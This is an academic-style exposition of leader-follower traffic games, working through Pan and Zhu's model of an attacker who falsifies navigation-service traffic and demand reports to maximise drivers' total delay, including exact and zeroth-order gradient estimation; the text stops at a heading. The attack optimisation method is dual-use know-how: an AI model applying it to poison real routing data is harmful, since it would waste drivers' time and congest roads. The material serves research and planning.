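# Estimating an attacker's gradient from observed outcomes in leader-follower learning

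## Leaders, followers and feedback limited to outcomes

A navigation service predicts travel times from the traffic data it collects and recommends routes. If someone falsifies the data, the predictions change, drivers who trust them take other roads, and congestion builds up in other places. Suppose an attacker wants to make the total delay as large as possible. The attacker can distort the data in very many ways, but after each attempt may learn only the total time that all drivers spent on the road, not which roads filled up or why. The attacker has to use a series of these totals to work out how to change the distortion next. Mathematically, this means estimating a gradient, the vector of slopes that points in the direction in which a quantity rises fastest, without observing any slope. Pan and Zhu (2022) analysed this attack in *On Poisoned Wardrop Equilibrium in Congestion Games*. Planners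 who set tolls face a problem of the same form.

Outsiders have distorted reported traffic before. In 2014 two students at the Technion, an Israeli university, built a system that simulated a jam on the navigation app Waze for hours and led motorists off their planned routes, according to Gravé-Lazi's *Technion students find way to hack Waze, create fake traffic jams*. In February 2020 the Berlin artist Simon Weckert published a video in which 99 smartphones produced virtual jams on Google Maps, according to Inquirer Technology's *Artist uses 99 smartphones to create virtual traffic jams on Google Maps* (2020). Pan and Zhu's attacker, who then learns from the resulting delay, exists only in simulation.

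The order of moves makes the situation a Stackelberg game. One player, the leader, commits to a choice first, anticipating how the other players, the followers, will respond. Here the attacker leads and the drivers follow, though the drivers need not know that there is an attacker. The more familiar Nash equilibrium applies to games in which everybody moves at once, and it is reached when nobody can gain by changing strategy alone. Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2019), in *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games*, found that the leader did better than under simultaneous play in both a location game and a model of two competing firms.

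### Where the drivers end up

To anticipate the drivers, the leader needs a theory of where traffic settles. The usual theory rests on two principles from Wardrop's *Some Theoretical Aspects of Road Traffic Research* (1952). Picture a network of road segments, or edges. Write qₑ for the amount of traffic on edge e and ℓₑ(qₑ) for the time it takes to cross that edge, which grows with the traffic. The time for a route is the sum over its edges, and each driver is too small a part of the traffic to affect it alone. A Wardrop equilibrium is a traffic pattern in which no driver can shorten the trip by switching route. All routes in use between the same two places then take equally long, and no unused route is quicker. The system optimum is the pattern with the smallest total travel time,

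S(q) = Σₑ qₑ ℓₑ(qₑ).

These two patterns generally differ because drivers do not bear the delay they impose on others. *Selfish Routing in Capacitated Networks* (Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses, 2004) traces this point back to nineteenth-century economics.

The smallest example, named after the economist Pigou, has two roads between the same two towns. One road always takes an hour. The other takes x hours when a fraction x of the drivers use it, so it is never slower than the first, and at equilibrium everybody takes it and spends an hour. Sakos (2025), in *Lecture 15—Price of Anarchy*, works out how a planner could minimize the average time. With a fraction x of drivers on the variable road, the average is x² + (1 − x) hours, which is smallest at x = ½, where it equals ¾ of an hour. Half the drivers would then take thirty minutes, and the other half would still take an hour.

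The price of anarchy of a network is its total travel time at equilibrium divided by the lowest achievable total. Here the totals are 1 and ¾, so the price of anarchy is 4/3. Roughgarden and Tardos (2001), in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, proved that no network does worse, whatever its size or layout, as long as the travel times are affine, meaning of the form ax + b with a and b not negative. Curved travel times can raise the ratio. For polynomial travel times of degree p, Roughgarden (2007), in *Routing Games*, gives a worst case that grows roughly like p/ln p. At degree four, a common choice in traffic engineering, his formula gives about 2.15. With no restriction on the shape of the curves, the ratio has no upper limit. Even then, Roughgarden and Tardos showed, selfish drivers never spend more time in total than an ideal planner would need to route twice as much traffic.

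How does one compute an equilibrium? Checking every route against every other is hopeless on a large network, but there is a way round it, which Roughgarden and Tardos credit to Beckmann and his co-authors in the 1950s. It replaces the game with a single minimisation, the Beckmann programme. Among all patterns that carry the required traffic, find the one that minimises

J(q) = Σₑ ∫ ℓₑ(z) dz, with each integral running from 0 to qₑ.

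Increasing the traffic on edge e by a small amount raises J by that amount times ℓₑ(qₑ). Moving a few drivers from route A to route B therefore changes J in proportion to the time on B minus the time on A. At the minimum no such move lowers J, so no route in use is slower than an alternative, which is Wardrop's condition. Minimizing J thus gives the equilibrium even though no driver is trying to minimize it. Travel times never fall as traffic increases, so J is convex (bowl-shaped) and a solver cannot get stuck at a local minimum that is not the global one. If travel times always rise with traffic, the equilibrium traffic on every edge is unique. The leader can then treat the drivers' response as a function that gives one traffic pattern for each choice the leader makes.

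Replacing each integral in J with qₑℓₑ(qₑ) gives the system optimum instead. Roughgarden shows that selfish drivers reach this optimum if, on each road, they pay a toll equal to the delay they cause others, which is qₑ times the slope of ℓₑ. In Pigou's network, travel time plus toll on the variable road is then 2x instead of x, and the drivers split evenly. A leader who changes what drivers perceive can therefore improve traffic as well as worsen it.

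### The reduced objective and its two-part gradient

A very small network is enough to show the spoiling. Take two identical roads and one unit of traffic, and let each road take as long as the share of traffic on it. The drivers split evenly, each trip takes ½, and no planner could do better. Now the leader makes the service report the first road as slower than it is, by an amount θ between 0 and 1. Drivers equalise the times they see. With a share x on the first road this means x + θ = 1 − x, so x = (1 − θ)/2. Pan and Zhu use the name poisoned Wardrop equilibrium for a pattern of this kind, which forms when drivers act on falsified travel times or falsified demand. The true total is

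S = x² + (1 − x)² = (1 + θ²)/2.

At θ = ½ the drivers spend a quarter more time than necessary. At θ = 1 the first road is empty and the total travel time is twice the optimum. Both roads have affine travel times, but the ratio can exceed 4/3 because the theorem covers only drivers who respond to true travel times, and these drivers do not. Pan and Zhu also find that inefficiency under attack exceeds the classical bounds in their simulated network.

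In general the leader has an objective L(θ, q) that depends on its own parameters θ, a vector with n entries, and on the traffic pattern q. By convention the leader minimises L, so an attacker's L contains the delay with a minus sign. Since q is the drivers' response q*(θ), the leader can substitute it and get a function of θ alone, the reduced objective

L(θ) = L(θ, q*(θ)).

*Zeroth-Order Stackelberg Control in Combinatorial Congestion Games* (Masiha, Elahi and colleagues, 2026) builds the same function for a leader with the opposite goal, a planner who adjusts tolls or road capacities to cut total travel time.

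The gradient of the reduced objective has two parts. Fiez and colleagues write it as a total derivative, which in the present notation is

∇L(θ) = ∂L/∂θ + (∂q*/∂θ)ᵀ ∂L/∂q, evaluated at q = q*(θ).

The term ∂L/∂θ is the direct effect of changing θ while the traffic stays where it is. The remaining term is the effect through the followers, which is how much the equilibrium shifts multiplied by how much that shift matters to the leader. If falsification in the two-road example takes the attacker effort θ²/4, then L = θ²/4 − S. At θ = 0.4 the direct part is +0.2, since more distortion means more effort, and the part through the drivers is −0.4. The sum is −0.2, so a leader who minimises L should distort more. A leader who ignored the drivers' response would instead reduce the distortion to zero.

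Such reversals can happen without anyone lying. Roughgarden describes Braess's paradox, in which a planner connects two existing routes with a road that takes no time to travel. If drivers kept their old routes, the new road would harm nobody, so its direct effect cannot be bad. But all the drivers switch to the route that uses it, and each trip takes 2 units of time instead of 1.5.

The part of the gradient that comes through the followers is also the hard part to compute, because the leader must know how the solution of the Beckmann programme changes with θ. That change depends on every travel-time curve in the network and on which routes are in use. At some values of θ the derivative does not exist. In the example this happens at θ = 1, where the first road becomes empty and further distortion stops having any effect.

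### What the leader can observe

If the gradient is available, the leader can use gradient descent. It starts somewhere, takes a small step against the gradient, and repeats:

θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ),

where η is the step size. When some values of θ are not allowed, the leader moves each new point back to the nearest allowed one. The procedure comes to rest where the gradient vanishes. Since L need not be convex, such a point may be only locally best, and Pan and Zhu accordingly aim for a local solution.

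How the leader gets ∇L(θ) depends on its access to the system. In the easiest case, the leader has the full model, with the network, the travel-time curves and the demand. It can then compute the equilibrium for any θ without testing θ on real drivers, and differentiate the result. *Differentiable Bilevel Programming for Stackelberg Congestion Games* (2022) uses this setting and treats the leader's task as an optimisation problem with a Wardrop equilibrium as its constraint.

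A leader without the model might still receive derivatives at the current point from a source that Pan and Zhu call a first-order oracle. In their attack, the oracle would have to supply the travel time on each edge, the traffic at the poisoned equilibrium, and the derivatives of the conditions that define that equilibrium. They concede that an attacker often has no such oracle.

The attacker observes only the value of the outcome at the point tried, with no derivative and no information on what another choice would have produced. This is called bandit feedback, after the gambler at a row of slot machines who sees what the chosen machine pays but never what the others would have paid. A method that uses only function values is called a zeroth-order, or derivative-free, method. The two-road example shows how such a method can estimate a slope. An attacker who tries θ = 0.4 observes a total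 of 0.58, and at θ = 0.5 the total is 0.625. Dividing the difference by 0.1 gives 0.45, which is exactly the slope of the total halfway between the two trials, and the attacker can calculate it without knowing anything about the roads.

Some leaders use only outcomes even when they have the model. Masiha and colleagues can compute equilibria, but they treat the solver as a black box and use only the totals it outputs. One reason is that derivatives may not exist. Another is speed, since on real road networks their method was as accurate as a baseline that differentiates through the solver and ran orders of magnitude faster.

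A leader who sees only outcomes loses much more in some games than in others. Bai, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Learning of Stackelberg Equilibria in General-Sum Games*, studied games in which a leader and a single follower each pick from a finite list of actions. The learner can try any pair of actions but sees only noisy rewards between 0 and 1. They proved that for any algorithm and any number of samples, there is a game with two actions on each side in which that algorithm has at least a one-in-three chance of ending up ½ or more below the best value. This is because a follower may be almost indifferent between two actions that give the leader very different rewards, and the learner cannot tell from noisy samples which one the follower will pick. The problem disappears if the follower's best action always beats the next best by a clear margin.

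Although drivers at a Wardrop equilibrium are indifferent between the routes in use, the number on each road is fixed, because if too many took one route, it would become slower and some would leave. Masiha and colleagues prove that the equilibrium traffic changes at most in proportion to a change in θ, provided, among other conditions, that travel time always rises with congestion at some minimum rate. Small changes by the leader then cannot cause a jump in the outcome.

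In *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study a defender who spreads protection over a set of targets each round, against attackers whose number and strength vary. After each round, the defender learns either who attacked and how strongly (full information) or only an aggregate result (bandit feedback). In both cases the defender's regret, its cumulative shortfall against the best fixed strategy in hindsight, grows only with the square root of the number of rounds T. The coarser feedback does not worsen this rate because the payoffs of all the defender's strategies can be calculated from those of a few basic ones. This calculation requires knowing the attackers' payoffs in advance, so someone who sees a city's total travel time and knows little else has no comparable method.

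A leader in that position faces three questions. The first is how to estimate the gradient from observed totals. Varying one parameter at a time works for two roads, but an attacker who can shift reported traffic between any two edges has a parameter for every ordered pair of edges, and would need thousands of trials for one step on even a modest network. The attacker can instead perturb all parameters at once in a random direction. The second question is how many samples, m per estimate, this takes to reach a given accuracy ε. The third is how the leader should time its moves to the followers' responses. Drivers take time to reach a new equilibrium after the reports change, so a leader that observes the total or changes the reports again too soon is learning from traffic that is still adjusting.

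## The attacker's objective and its exact gradient

Pan and Zhu let the attacker misreport where real traffic is by choosing two matrices, F and D. The matrix F redistributes reported flow among the roads. Its entry in row i and column j is the share of road j's traffic that the attacker reports on road i. The matrix D similarly moves reported trips from one origin-destination pair (a start and an end point) to another. Both matrices are column-stochastic, which means that no entry is negative and every column adds up to 1. The attacker can therefore shift reported vehicles but cannot create or delete any, so an operator who checks only the totals finds nothing wrong. Under honest reporting, both matrices are the identity. The vector θ lists all the entries of F and D.

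A network with two parallel roads shows the mechanism. One unit of traffic has to cross, and the latencies (travel times that depend on congestion) are x₁ on road 1 and x₂ + 0.5 on road 2, where x₁ and x₂ are the shares of traffic. Without an attack, 0.75 of the drivers take road 1 and both latencies are 0.75. Now suppose that the attacker reports a fifth of road 1's traffic on road 2, so that the first column of F is (0.8, 0.2), and that the navigation service computes latencies from the reported flows. The reported flows are at first 0.6 and 0.4, so road 1 looks much faster than road 2. Drivers move to road 1 until the two roads look equally fast, with 0.9375 of the drivers on road 1. The reported flows are then 0.75 and 0.25, the same as before the attack, so they do not reveal it in this network. However, a driver who timed the trip on road 1 would measure 0.9375 instead of the 0.75 that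 the service reported.

The attacker in *PRADA* (2024) falsifies demand differently, adding fabricated trips to the genuine ones and so raising the reported total. The follower in the game is the recommendation system. The attacker wants a chosen amount of genuine traffic on one target road and counts the resources spent on fake trips as the cost. Pan and Zhu's attacker has no target road and cares about total delay.

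### Distortion against delay

Pan and Zhu's attacker minimises

L(θ) = ½‖θ − θ₀‖² − γ · S(q*(θ)) / S_opt.

Here θ₀ is the honest report, and ½‖θ − θ₀‖² is half the sum of the squared differences from it. This term measures the distortion and can represent effort or the risk of discovery. The fraction is the poisoned price of anarchy, which is the true total latency S at the poisoned equilibrium q*(θ) divided by S_opt, the lowest total latency a planner could achieve. S_opt is constant because it refers to the network without the attack. The positive number γ sets the weight of the price of anarchy relative to the distortion term. At γ = 0 the attacker would report honestly, and as γ grows the attacker accepts more distortion for the same extra delay.

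The two-road network allows an exact solution if a single number replaces the matrices. Let the attacker add a false delay a to road 2. (Moving a fifth of road 1's reported traffic, as above, affects drivers in the same way as a = 0.375.) Drivers equalise the latencies they see, so x₁ = x₂ + 0.5 + a, and since the shares add up to 1,

x₁ = 0.75 + a/2.

The true total latency contains no false delay, because nobody actually spends that time on the road:

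S = x₁² + x₂(x₂ + 0.5) = 0.75 + 0.25a + a²/2.

A planner would put 0.625 of the traffic on road 1 and reach S_opt = 0.71875. The honest equilibrium is thus about 4% worse than the optimum. Take γ = 0.359375, which is half of S_opt and makes the arithmetic easy. Then

L(a) = a²/2 − ½(0.75 + 0.25a + a²/2) = 0.25a² − 0.125a − 0.375,

with slope 0.5a − 0.125. At a = 0 the slope is −0.125, so a little distortion pays. The slope reaches zero at a = 0.25, where L has its minimum of −0.390625. At that point 0.875 of the drivers are on road 1, the total latency is 0.84375, and the poisoned price of anarchy is about 1.17.

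These formulas hold only up to a = 0.5, where x₁ reaches 1 and road 2 is empty. A larger false delay cannot move anyone else, so the total stays at 1 and L becomes a²/2 − 0.5, which increases with a.

The best false delay is sensitive to γ. Halving γ cuts it from 0.25 to about 0.083. Raising γ by a third, to about 0.479, doubles it to 0.5 and empties road 2. Increasing γ further doesn't change the best false delay, so all attackers with a γ above that value choose the same one.

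### Which points count as solutions

Pan and Zhu look for a differential Stackelberg equilibrium, which Fiez and colleagues defined for games with continuous choices. It consists of a leader's choice and the followers' response to it. The response must satisfy the followers' own optimality condition. The total derivative of the leader's objective, which includes the effect through the followers, must be zero. The Hessian of the reduced objective L, the matrix of its second derivatives, must be positive definite, so that L curves upwards in every direction. These conditions make the leader's choice a strict local minimum. A full Stackelberg equilibrium requires a global minimum, which a test at one point cannot establish.

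In the two-road network, a = 0.25 with x₁ = 0.875 is such a point, since the slope is zero and the second derivative is 0.5.

The Hessian condition matters even in small examples. On the two identical roads from earlier, a false delay θ raises the total latency from ½ to (1 + θ²)/2. With the same kind of objective, L = θ²/2 − γ(1 + θ²). The slope of L at θ = 0 is zero for every γ, because the honest equilibrium is already the planner's optimum and small shifts of traffic away from an optimum barely raise the total latency. The second derivative is 1 − 2γ, so honest reporting is a minimum when γ < ½ and a maximum when γ > ½. When it is a maximum, an attacker who starts from the honest report and follows the exact gradient stays at the worst available point, though any small random disturbance would move the attacker away from it.

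In the matrix version, the attacker cannot change the entries of θ independently. Changes must preserve the column sums, and at the honest report the off-diagonal entries are already zero and can only increase. The zero-gradient test therefore applies only to the allowed directions, and at the edge of the allowed set it is enough that no allowed direction lowers L.

*Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025), a textbook on traffic assignment, uses the example of a planner who invests in roads to explain why the leader's problem is not convex. The equilibrium under the average of two investment plans is generally not the average of the two plans' equilibria, since the plans may bring different routes into use. Even checking whether a stationary point is a local optimum can be hard in larger problems. *Differentiable Bilevel Programming for Stackelberg Congestion Games* cites a proof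 that this check is NP-hard for two-level problems, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

### Differentiating through the equilibrium

The direct part of the gradient is simply θ − θ₀. The part through the drivers starts from the effect of traffic on the total latency. Since S adds up qₑℓₑ(qₑ) over the roads, one more driver on road e raises it by

cₑ = ℓₑ(qₑ) + qₑℓₑ′(qₑ),

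the driver's own latency plus the delay imposed on everyone else there. Economists call this the marginal cost.

The dependence of traffic on θ is harder to work out, because the equilibrium q*(θ) is the solution of a system of equations and has no direct formula. For a network with one origin, let z contain the flow on each road in use and the shortest travel time from the origin to each junction. At every junction, inflow must equal outflow plus the trips that end there. Along every road in use, the time to the far end must equal the time to the near end plus the latency that drivers perceive. The time to the origin is zero. We write this system as G(θ, z) = 0.

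If θ changes a little, z has to change so that G stays at zero. To first order this means

(∂G/∂θ) dθ + (∂G/∂z) dz = 0, and therefore ∂z/∂θ = −(∂G/∂z)⁻¹ ∂G/∂θ.

The implicit function theorem justifies this as long as the matrix ∂G/∂z is invertible. The theorem is a standard tool in parametric optimisation, which studies how the solution of an optimisation problem changes when its data change. Pan and Zhu adapt some of their lemmas from Still's *Lectures on Parametric Optimization* (2018), which uses traffic equilibrium as an application.

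The flows are part of z, so the formula contains ∂q*/∂θ. Putting the pieces together gives the exact gradient:

∇L(θ) = (θ − θ₀) − (γ/S_opt) (∂q*/∂θ)ᵀ c, where c lists the marginal costs cₑ at q*(θ).

In the two-road network, G is the single equation 2x₁ − 1.5 − a = 0. Its derivative is 2 with respect to x₁, the sum of the two latency slopes, and −1 with respect to a, so dx₁/da = ½. At a = 0 the marginal costs are 1.5 on road 1 and 1 on road 2. Each extra unit of false delay moves half a unit of traffic from road 2 to road 1, so the total rises by ½(1.5 − 1) = 0.25. Multiplying by −γ/S_opt = −½ gives −0.125, as before.

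For larger networks, *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* finds the same derivatives without inverting a matrix by hand. It solves a second, easier traffic problem that replaces every latency curve with a straight line whose slope is the curve's slope at the current equilibrium. This problem adds a constant delay to the road whose latency changes, sets demand to zero, and restricts traffic to the routes already in use. It also allows negative flows, because flows now represent changes. The equilibrium of this second problem gives the derivatives.

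The book applies the method to a version of Braess's network in which 6 units of demand split evenly over three routes of 92 minutes each. One route uses a connecting road in the middle. Slowing that road shortens every trip, at a rate of 9/13 of a minute per minute of added delay, because drivers leave the two busiest roads, which the connecting road feeds. If the added delay is false, drivers shift in the same way, but those who still use the connecting road do not lose the extra time. The total travel time, initially 552 vehicle-minutes, then falls at a rate of about 6.2 per false minute, so exaggerating the delay on this road would help drivers. To cause harm, the attacker would have to understate that delay or exaggerate the delay on one of the two lightly used outer roads, where each false minute adds about 3.1 vehicle-minutes. An attacker cannot tell from a road alone whether exaggerating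 its delay would help or harm drivers.

Repeating this calculation for every parameter would be slow, but a symmetry helps. A false minute on road i changes the traffic on road j by as much as a false minute on road j changes the traffic on road i. *Sensitivity analysis of the perturbed utility stochastic traffic equilibrium* (2024) proves such a symmetry for a related model in which drivers spread over several routes instead of all choosing the fastest. In the artificial network, the attacker can therefore add a delay to every road at once, equal to that road's marginal cost, and compute how traffic would shift. The shift on road e is the derivative of the total latency with respect to a false delay on road e, so one computation gives the derivatives for all the roads. In the two-road network, the delays are 1.5 and 1, and the traffic on road 2 rises by 0.25, which matches the slope of the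 total latency with respect to a.

The same derivatives can also help planners improve a road network. *Sensitivity analysis for network aggregative games* (2017) models a finite number of players, each controlling a noticeable amount of traffic, and derives the sensitivity of total travel time from that of the flows. A planner can use the result to find the road improvement that reduces total travel time most, at least for small changes, and to detect Braess's paradox before building anything.

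### When the gradient exists

The formula depends on knowing which roads are in use, because the equations in G cover only those roads. Each empty road has a constraint that its flow cannot fall below zero, and the constraint's multiplier is the amount by which the road is slower than the best alternative. The gradient exists if all these multipliers are positive, meaning that every empty road is strictly slower than the routes in use. Under this condition, called strict complementarity, a small change in θ leaves the set of roads in use unchanged.

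*The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games as a Function of the Demand* (Cominetti, Dose and Scarsini, 2019) proves the corresponding result for a network with one origin and one destination when the demand changes. The proof also shows why ∂G/∂z is invertible. If it were not, some nonzero change in the flows would keep every equation satisfied while the data stayed the same. Any such change would have to minimise ½ Σ ℓₑ′(qₑ)uₑ² over all changes u that keep inflow equal to outflow at every junction. If every latency slope is positive, the only minimiser is u = 0, a contradiction. The argument carries over directly to false delays of fixed size, since they don't change the slopes.

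In the two-road network, strict complementarity fails at a = 0.5, because road 2 is empty and the false delay makes it look exactly as slow as road 1. At a = 0.6, road 2 looks slower by 0.1, so strict complementarity holds again and the gradient exists, but with a different formula. The slope of L jumps from 0.125 to 0.5 at a = 0.5.

*Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* plays down isolated points where the formula fails, on the ground that there are finitely many and a demand chosen at random hits one with probability zero. *Sensitivity analysis of the perturbed utility stochastic traffic equilibrium* supports this for its own model, where under a regularity condition the exceptional set of road costs has measure zero. But Cominetti and colleagues found that, as demand varies, the number of points at which the set of fastest routes changes can grow exponentially with the size of the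 network even if all latencies are affine, and can be infinite with general latencies. They also proved that, with affine latencies, the price of anarchy as a function of demand can reach its maximum only at such a point. Attackers also don't choose at random, and in the two-road network an attacker with a large γ chooses a = 0.5, the single point at which the formula fails.

### How steep and how curved

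Two constants describe how well behaved the objective is. The constant L₀ bounds how fast the objective itself can change, and L₁ bounds how fast its gradient can change:

|L(θ) − L(θ′)| ≤ L₀‖θ − θ′‖ and ‖∇L(θ) − ∇L(θ′)‖ ≤ L₁‖θ − θ′‖.

A function is Lipschitz if its L₀ is finite and smooth if its L₁ is finite. Pan and Zhu need both constants to control the error of the gradient they estimate from outcomes.

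The exact gradient shows what L₀ depends on. Its length is at most the size of the distortion plus the product of γ/S_opt, the largest marginal costs and the largest response of the traffic. Masiha and colleagues bound that response by B/α, where B limits how fast the perceived latencies can change with θ and α is, in the simplest case, the smallest latency slope on any road. The response can be large when latencies barely rise with traffic, because a small distortion then moves many drivers. In the two-road network, reducing both slopes from 1 to 0.1 would raise the response from ½ to 5, until one road emptied.

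These formulas use only the flows on individual roads, which helps because flows on whole routes can change much more abruptly with demand. Cominetti and colleagues recall a result for networks with one origin and one destination: a tiny increase in demand can move all the traffic to an entirely different set of routes, yet the load on each road changes by no more than the increase.

L₁ also depends on how the response changes, and therefore on the curvature of the latencies. In the two-road network with the chosen γ, L₀ = 0.125 and L₁ = 0.5 are valid for a between 0 and 0.5. No finite L₁ is valid on an interval with 0.5 in its interior, because the slope jumps there. Up to a = 0.5, the attacker can use L₁ to choose a safe step size. With step size η = 1/L₁ = 2, one gradient step from a = 0 lands exactly on the minimum at 0.25. With η = 4, it lands on 0.5, where L is −0.375, the same as at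 the start.

Since γ multiplies the whole delay term, raising it generally makes the objective steeper, but its effect on the curvature is less uniform. Below the kink, the second derivative in the two-road network is 1 − γ/0.71875, so a moderate γ reduces the positive curvature that the distortion term creates. The second derivative is zero at γ = 0.71875 and negative above that, so no point with 0 < a < 0.5 can be a differential Stackelberg equilibrium.

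### What the attacker would have to know

To give the exact gradient, a first-order oracle would have to supply the flow, latency and latency slope of every road, and the active constraints (the roads that carry no traffic from each origin). The gradient also depends on S_opt, but only through one constant.

An attacker with good public data might be able to estimate flows, latencies and slopes closely. Traffic sensors count vehicles, and according to *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I*, standard latency curves require only each road's free-flow travel time and capacity, both of which are easy to estimate.

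The active constraints are harder, because they depend on who is going where. The same textbook notes that practical networks typically have tens of thousands of roads but millions of origin-destination pairs, so road counts cannot determine the demand. If trips can start and end at any junction, even the absurd assumption that each driver travels only to the next junction fits every count perfectly. Two demand patterns can produce identical road flows with different drivers. Those drivers may have different alternative routes, so the same falsified report can push them in different directions.

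The gradient is also hard to compute. *Differentiable Bilevel Programming for Stackelberg Congestion Games* reports that conventional sensitivity analysis stores and inverts matrices that can have hundreds of thousands of rows on real networks. In its experiments on road design and tolls, the conventional method could match the quality of the best solutions but was far less scalable and numerically stable. The paper instead differentiates automatically through a simulation of how drivers adjust, which avoids the matrix but still requires the latency curves and the demand. Pan and Zhu's attacker has neither and sees only one total per attempt.

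## Estimating the gradient from one outcome per trial

From single totals the attacker can still estimate the gradient of a slightly blurred version of L. Blurring replaces the value at θ by the average over all points within a distance r, the smoothing radius:

L_r(θ) = E[L(θ + v)], where v is a random point in the ball of radius r.

E denotes the average over points drawn uniformly from the ball. The blurred objective is useful because its gradient depends only on values of L, which the attacker observes.

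### The smoothing identity

With a single parameter, the ball is the interval from θ − r to θ + r. If θ increases by a tiny amount h, the interval gains a strip of width h at its upper end and loses one at its lower end. The points in between stay where they are and contribute nothing to the change. The slope of the average is therefore

[L(θ + r) − L(θ − r)] / (2r).

The attacker can estimate this slope from one trial at a time. It tosses a coin to choose u = r or u = −r, observes L(θ + u), and computes L(θ + u)·u/r². The result is L(θ + r)/r when u = r and −L(θ − r)/r when u = −r, so the average of the two equals the slope above.

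The argument is the same for n parameters. Moving the ball a little way in some direction adds a thin layer at the front and removes one at the back. At a surface point u, the thickness of the layer is the distance moved multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the movement and the outward direction u/r. At the back the cosine is negative, which accounts for the loss. Adding up the layers gives

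∇ ∫ L(θ + v) dv = ∫ L(θ + u) (u/r) dA,

with the left integral over the ball and the right one over its surface, the sphere. This is a form of the divergence theorem, which converts an integral over a region into one over its boundary. Dividing the left side by the volume of the ball gives ∇L_r(θ). The integral on the right equals the surface area times the average over the sphere, and the ratio of area to volume is n/r. Hence

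∇L_r(θ) = (n/r²) · E[L(θ + u) u], where u is a random point on the sphere of radius r.

The one-point estimate is a single sample of the quantity being averaged, (n/r²) L(θ + u) u. The derivation does not require L to be differentiable, so the identity holds even where L has kinks.

Flaxman, Kalai and McMahan proved the identity in *Online convex optimization in the bandit setting* (2008, first circulated in 2004) and built a learning method on it. Their example is a company that decides each week how much to spend on several advertising channels and learns only the week's total profit. Conditions may change from week to week, so the company can test only one budget on each week's profit function. They proved that if the cost functions are convex, the average weekly loss of gradient descent with one-point estimates approaches that of the best fixed budget in hindsight.

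Spall had already estimated a whole gradient from one measurement in *A One-measurement Form of Simultaneous Stochastic Approximation* (1997), and Flaxman and his co-authors credit Granichin with a similar proposal. *Bandit Convex Optimisation* (2024), a textbook, traces the version with a random point on a sphere back to Nemirovsky and Yudin in 1983. *Capacity-Constrained Online Convex Optimization with Delayed Feedback* (2026) calls it the standard approach when each function can be queried only once.

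### How one total can inform every slope

It may seem odd that a single number can say anything about thousands of slopes. For small r, the outcome is roughly

L(θ + u) ≈ L(θ) + g₁u₁ + g₂u₂ + … + gₙuₙ,

where g is the gradient and u₁ to uₙ are the entries of u. The total mixes the effects of all the perturbations. To recover g₁, multiply by u₁ and average over many draws. The term L(θ)u₁ averages to zero because u₁ is as often positive as negative. The terms gⱼuⱼu₁ with j ≠ 1 also average to zero, because the signs of different entries are unrelated. Only g₁u₁² remains. The squares of the n entries add up to r², so each averages r²/n, and multiplying by n/r² leaves g₁. The same outcomes, multiplied by u₂ instead, give g₂.

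The two-road network gives an exact example of this when the attacker has two parameters, a false delay a₁ on road 1 and a false delay a₂ on road 2. The drivers respond only to the difference a₂ − a₁, and the distortion term is ½(a₁² + a₂²). With the same γ as before, the gradient at the honest report is (+0.125, −0.125). Suppose r = 0.1 and the perturbations are restricted to the four diagonal directions, so each false delay rises or falls by about 0.071. Since L is quadratic here, these four points give the same average as the full circle.

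| Change in a₁ | Change in a₂ | Outcome L | Estimate for a₁ | Estimate for a₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up | up | −0.3700 | −5.233 | −5.233 |
| down | down | −0.3700 | +5.233 | +5.233 |
| down | up | −0.3927 | +5.553 | −5.553 |
| up | down | −0.3573 | −5.053 | +5.053 |
| Average | | | +0.125 | −0.125 |

Every outcome enters both columns, and both averages are right. With 100 parameters, each trial would contribute to 100 averages.

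Spall's method moves every parameter up or down by the same amount c and estimates each slope as the outcome divided by that parameter's change. For these perturbations, his formula and the one-point formula give identical estimates. They differ for other perturbations because Spall's formula divides the outcome by each change, while the one-point formula multiplies by it. Spall therefore has to exclude distributions that often produce changes close to zero.

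A single draw is still a poor estimate of the gradient, because it always points along the direction tried or directly against it, whatever the true gradient is. Pan and Zhu's simulated road network has 76 roads, and its flow matrix F has 5,776 entries. In a space of that size, the gradient's component along a random direction is typically about 1/76 of the gradient's length, so each draw is almost perpendicular to the gradient. Only averaging many draws removes the perpendicular part.

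Averaging over more trials cannot remove the effect of blurring. The mean of the one-point estimate is exactly ∇L_r, but as *On the Optimal Construction of Unbiased Gradient Estimators for Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2025) notes, the estimate is biased for ∇L. In the two-road network with a single false delay a, the true slope at a = 0.45 is 0.1. With r = 0.1, the attacker tries 0.35 and 0.55. Because 0.55 is beyond the kink at 0.5, the mean estimate is 0.197 however many trials the attacker runs. With r = 0.05, neither trial goes past the kink, and the mean is exactly 0.1.

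Where L is smooth, ∇L_r is the average of ∇L over the ball, and each gradient in the ball differs from the one at the centre by at most L₁r, so the bias is also at most L₁r. Pan and Zhu choose r below ε/(2L₁), which keeps the bias below half of the permitted error ε. The bias is often smaller than this bound because errors on opposite sides of θ partly cancel. Spall assumes that L has three derivatives and finds a bias proportional to the square of the perturbation size. For a quadratic objective, the errors cancel completely. For example, blurring the two-road objective with r = 0.1 raises it by 0.0008 everywhere below the kink, so the slope there does not change.

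### Pan and Zhu's algorithm

Pan and Zhu turn the estimate into a learning procedure for the attacker, who starts each round with a flow matrix F and a demand matrix D. The attacker draws a random matrix u of length r (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), adds it to F, and moves the result to the nearest column-stochastic matrix so that it is an allowed report. D stays as it is. The drivers settle into the poisoned equilibrium for these reports, and the attacker records the outcome L. A separate trial perturbs D by a random matrix v and leaves F alone. After m trials of each kind, the attacker updates F by

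F ← Proj[F − η (n_F/(m r²)) Σ Lᵢuᵢ],

where Proj means moving to the nearest allowed matrix, n_F is the number of entries of F, and the sum runs over the m outcomes. The update for D has the same form. One round thus takes 2m equilibria, and T rounds take 2mT.

The attacker observes only the total latency S, never L directly. The distortion term depends on the attacker's own choices, so the attacker can calculate it with simple arithmetic. An attacker who picks a weight for S directly does not need S_opt.

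The attacker knows the distortion term's gradient, θ − θ₀, exactly, so it could estimate only the delay term's gradient and add θ − θ₀ afterwards. This gives the same mean, but in the two-road network at a = 0 it doesn't reduce the noise. With r = 0.1, the standard deviation of a draw is 3.775 when the attacker estimates only the delay term's gradient and 3.725 when it estimates the whole objective's.

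Flaxman and colleagues update after every outcome, so their method takes many small, very noisy steps, and the noise averages out over those steps. Pan and Zhu's method averages m outcomes before each update. It takes fewer steps, each with a better gradient estimate, and keeps the reports near one point while the attacker collects the outcomes.

### Noise, and subtracting a baseline

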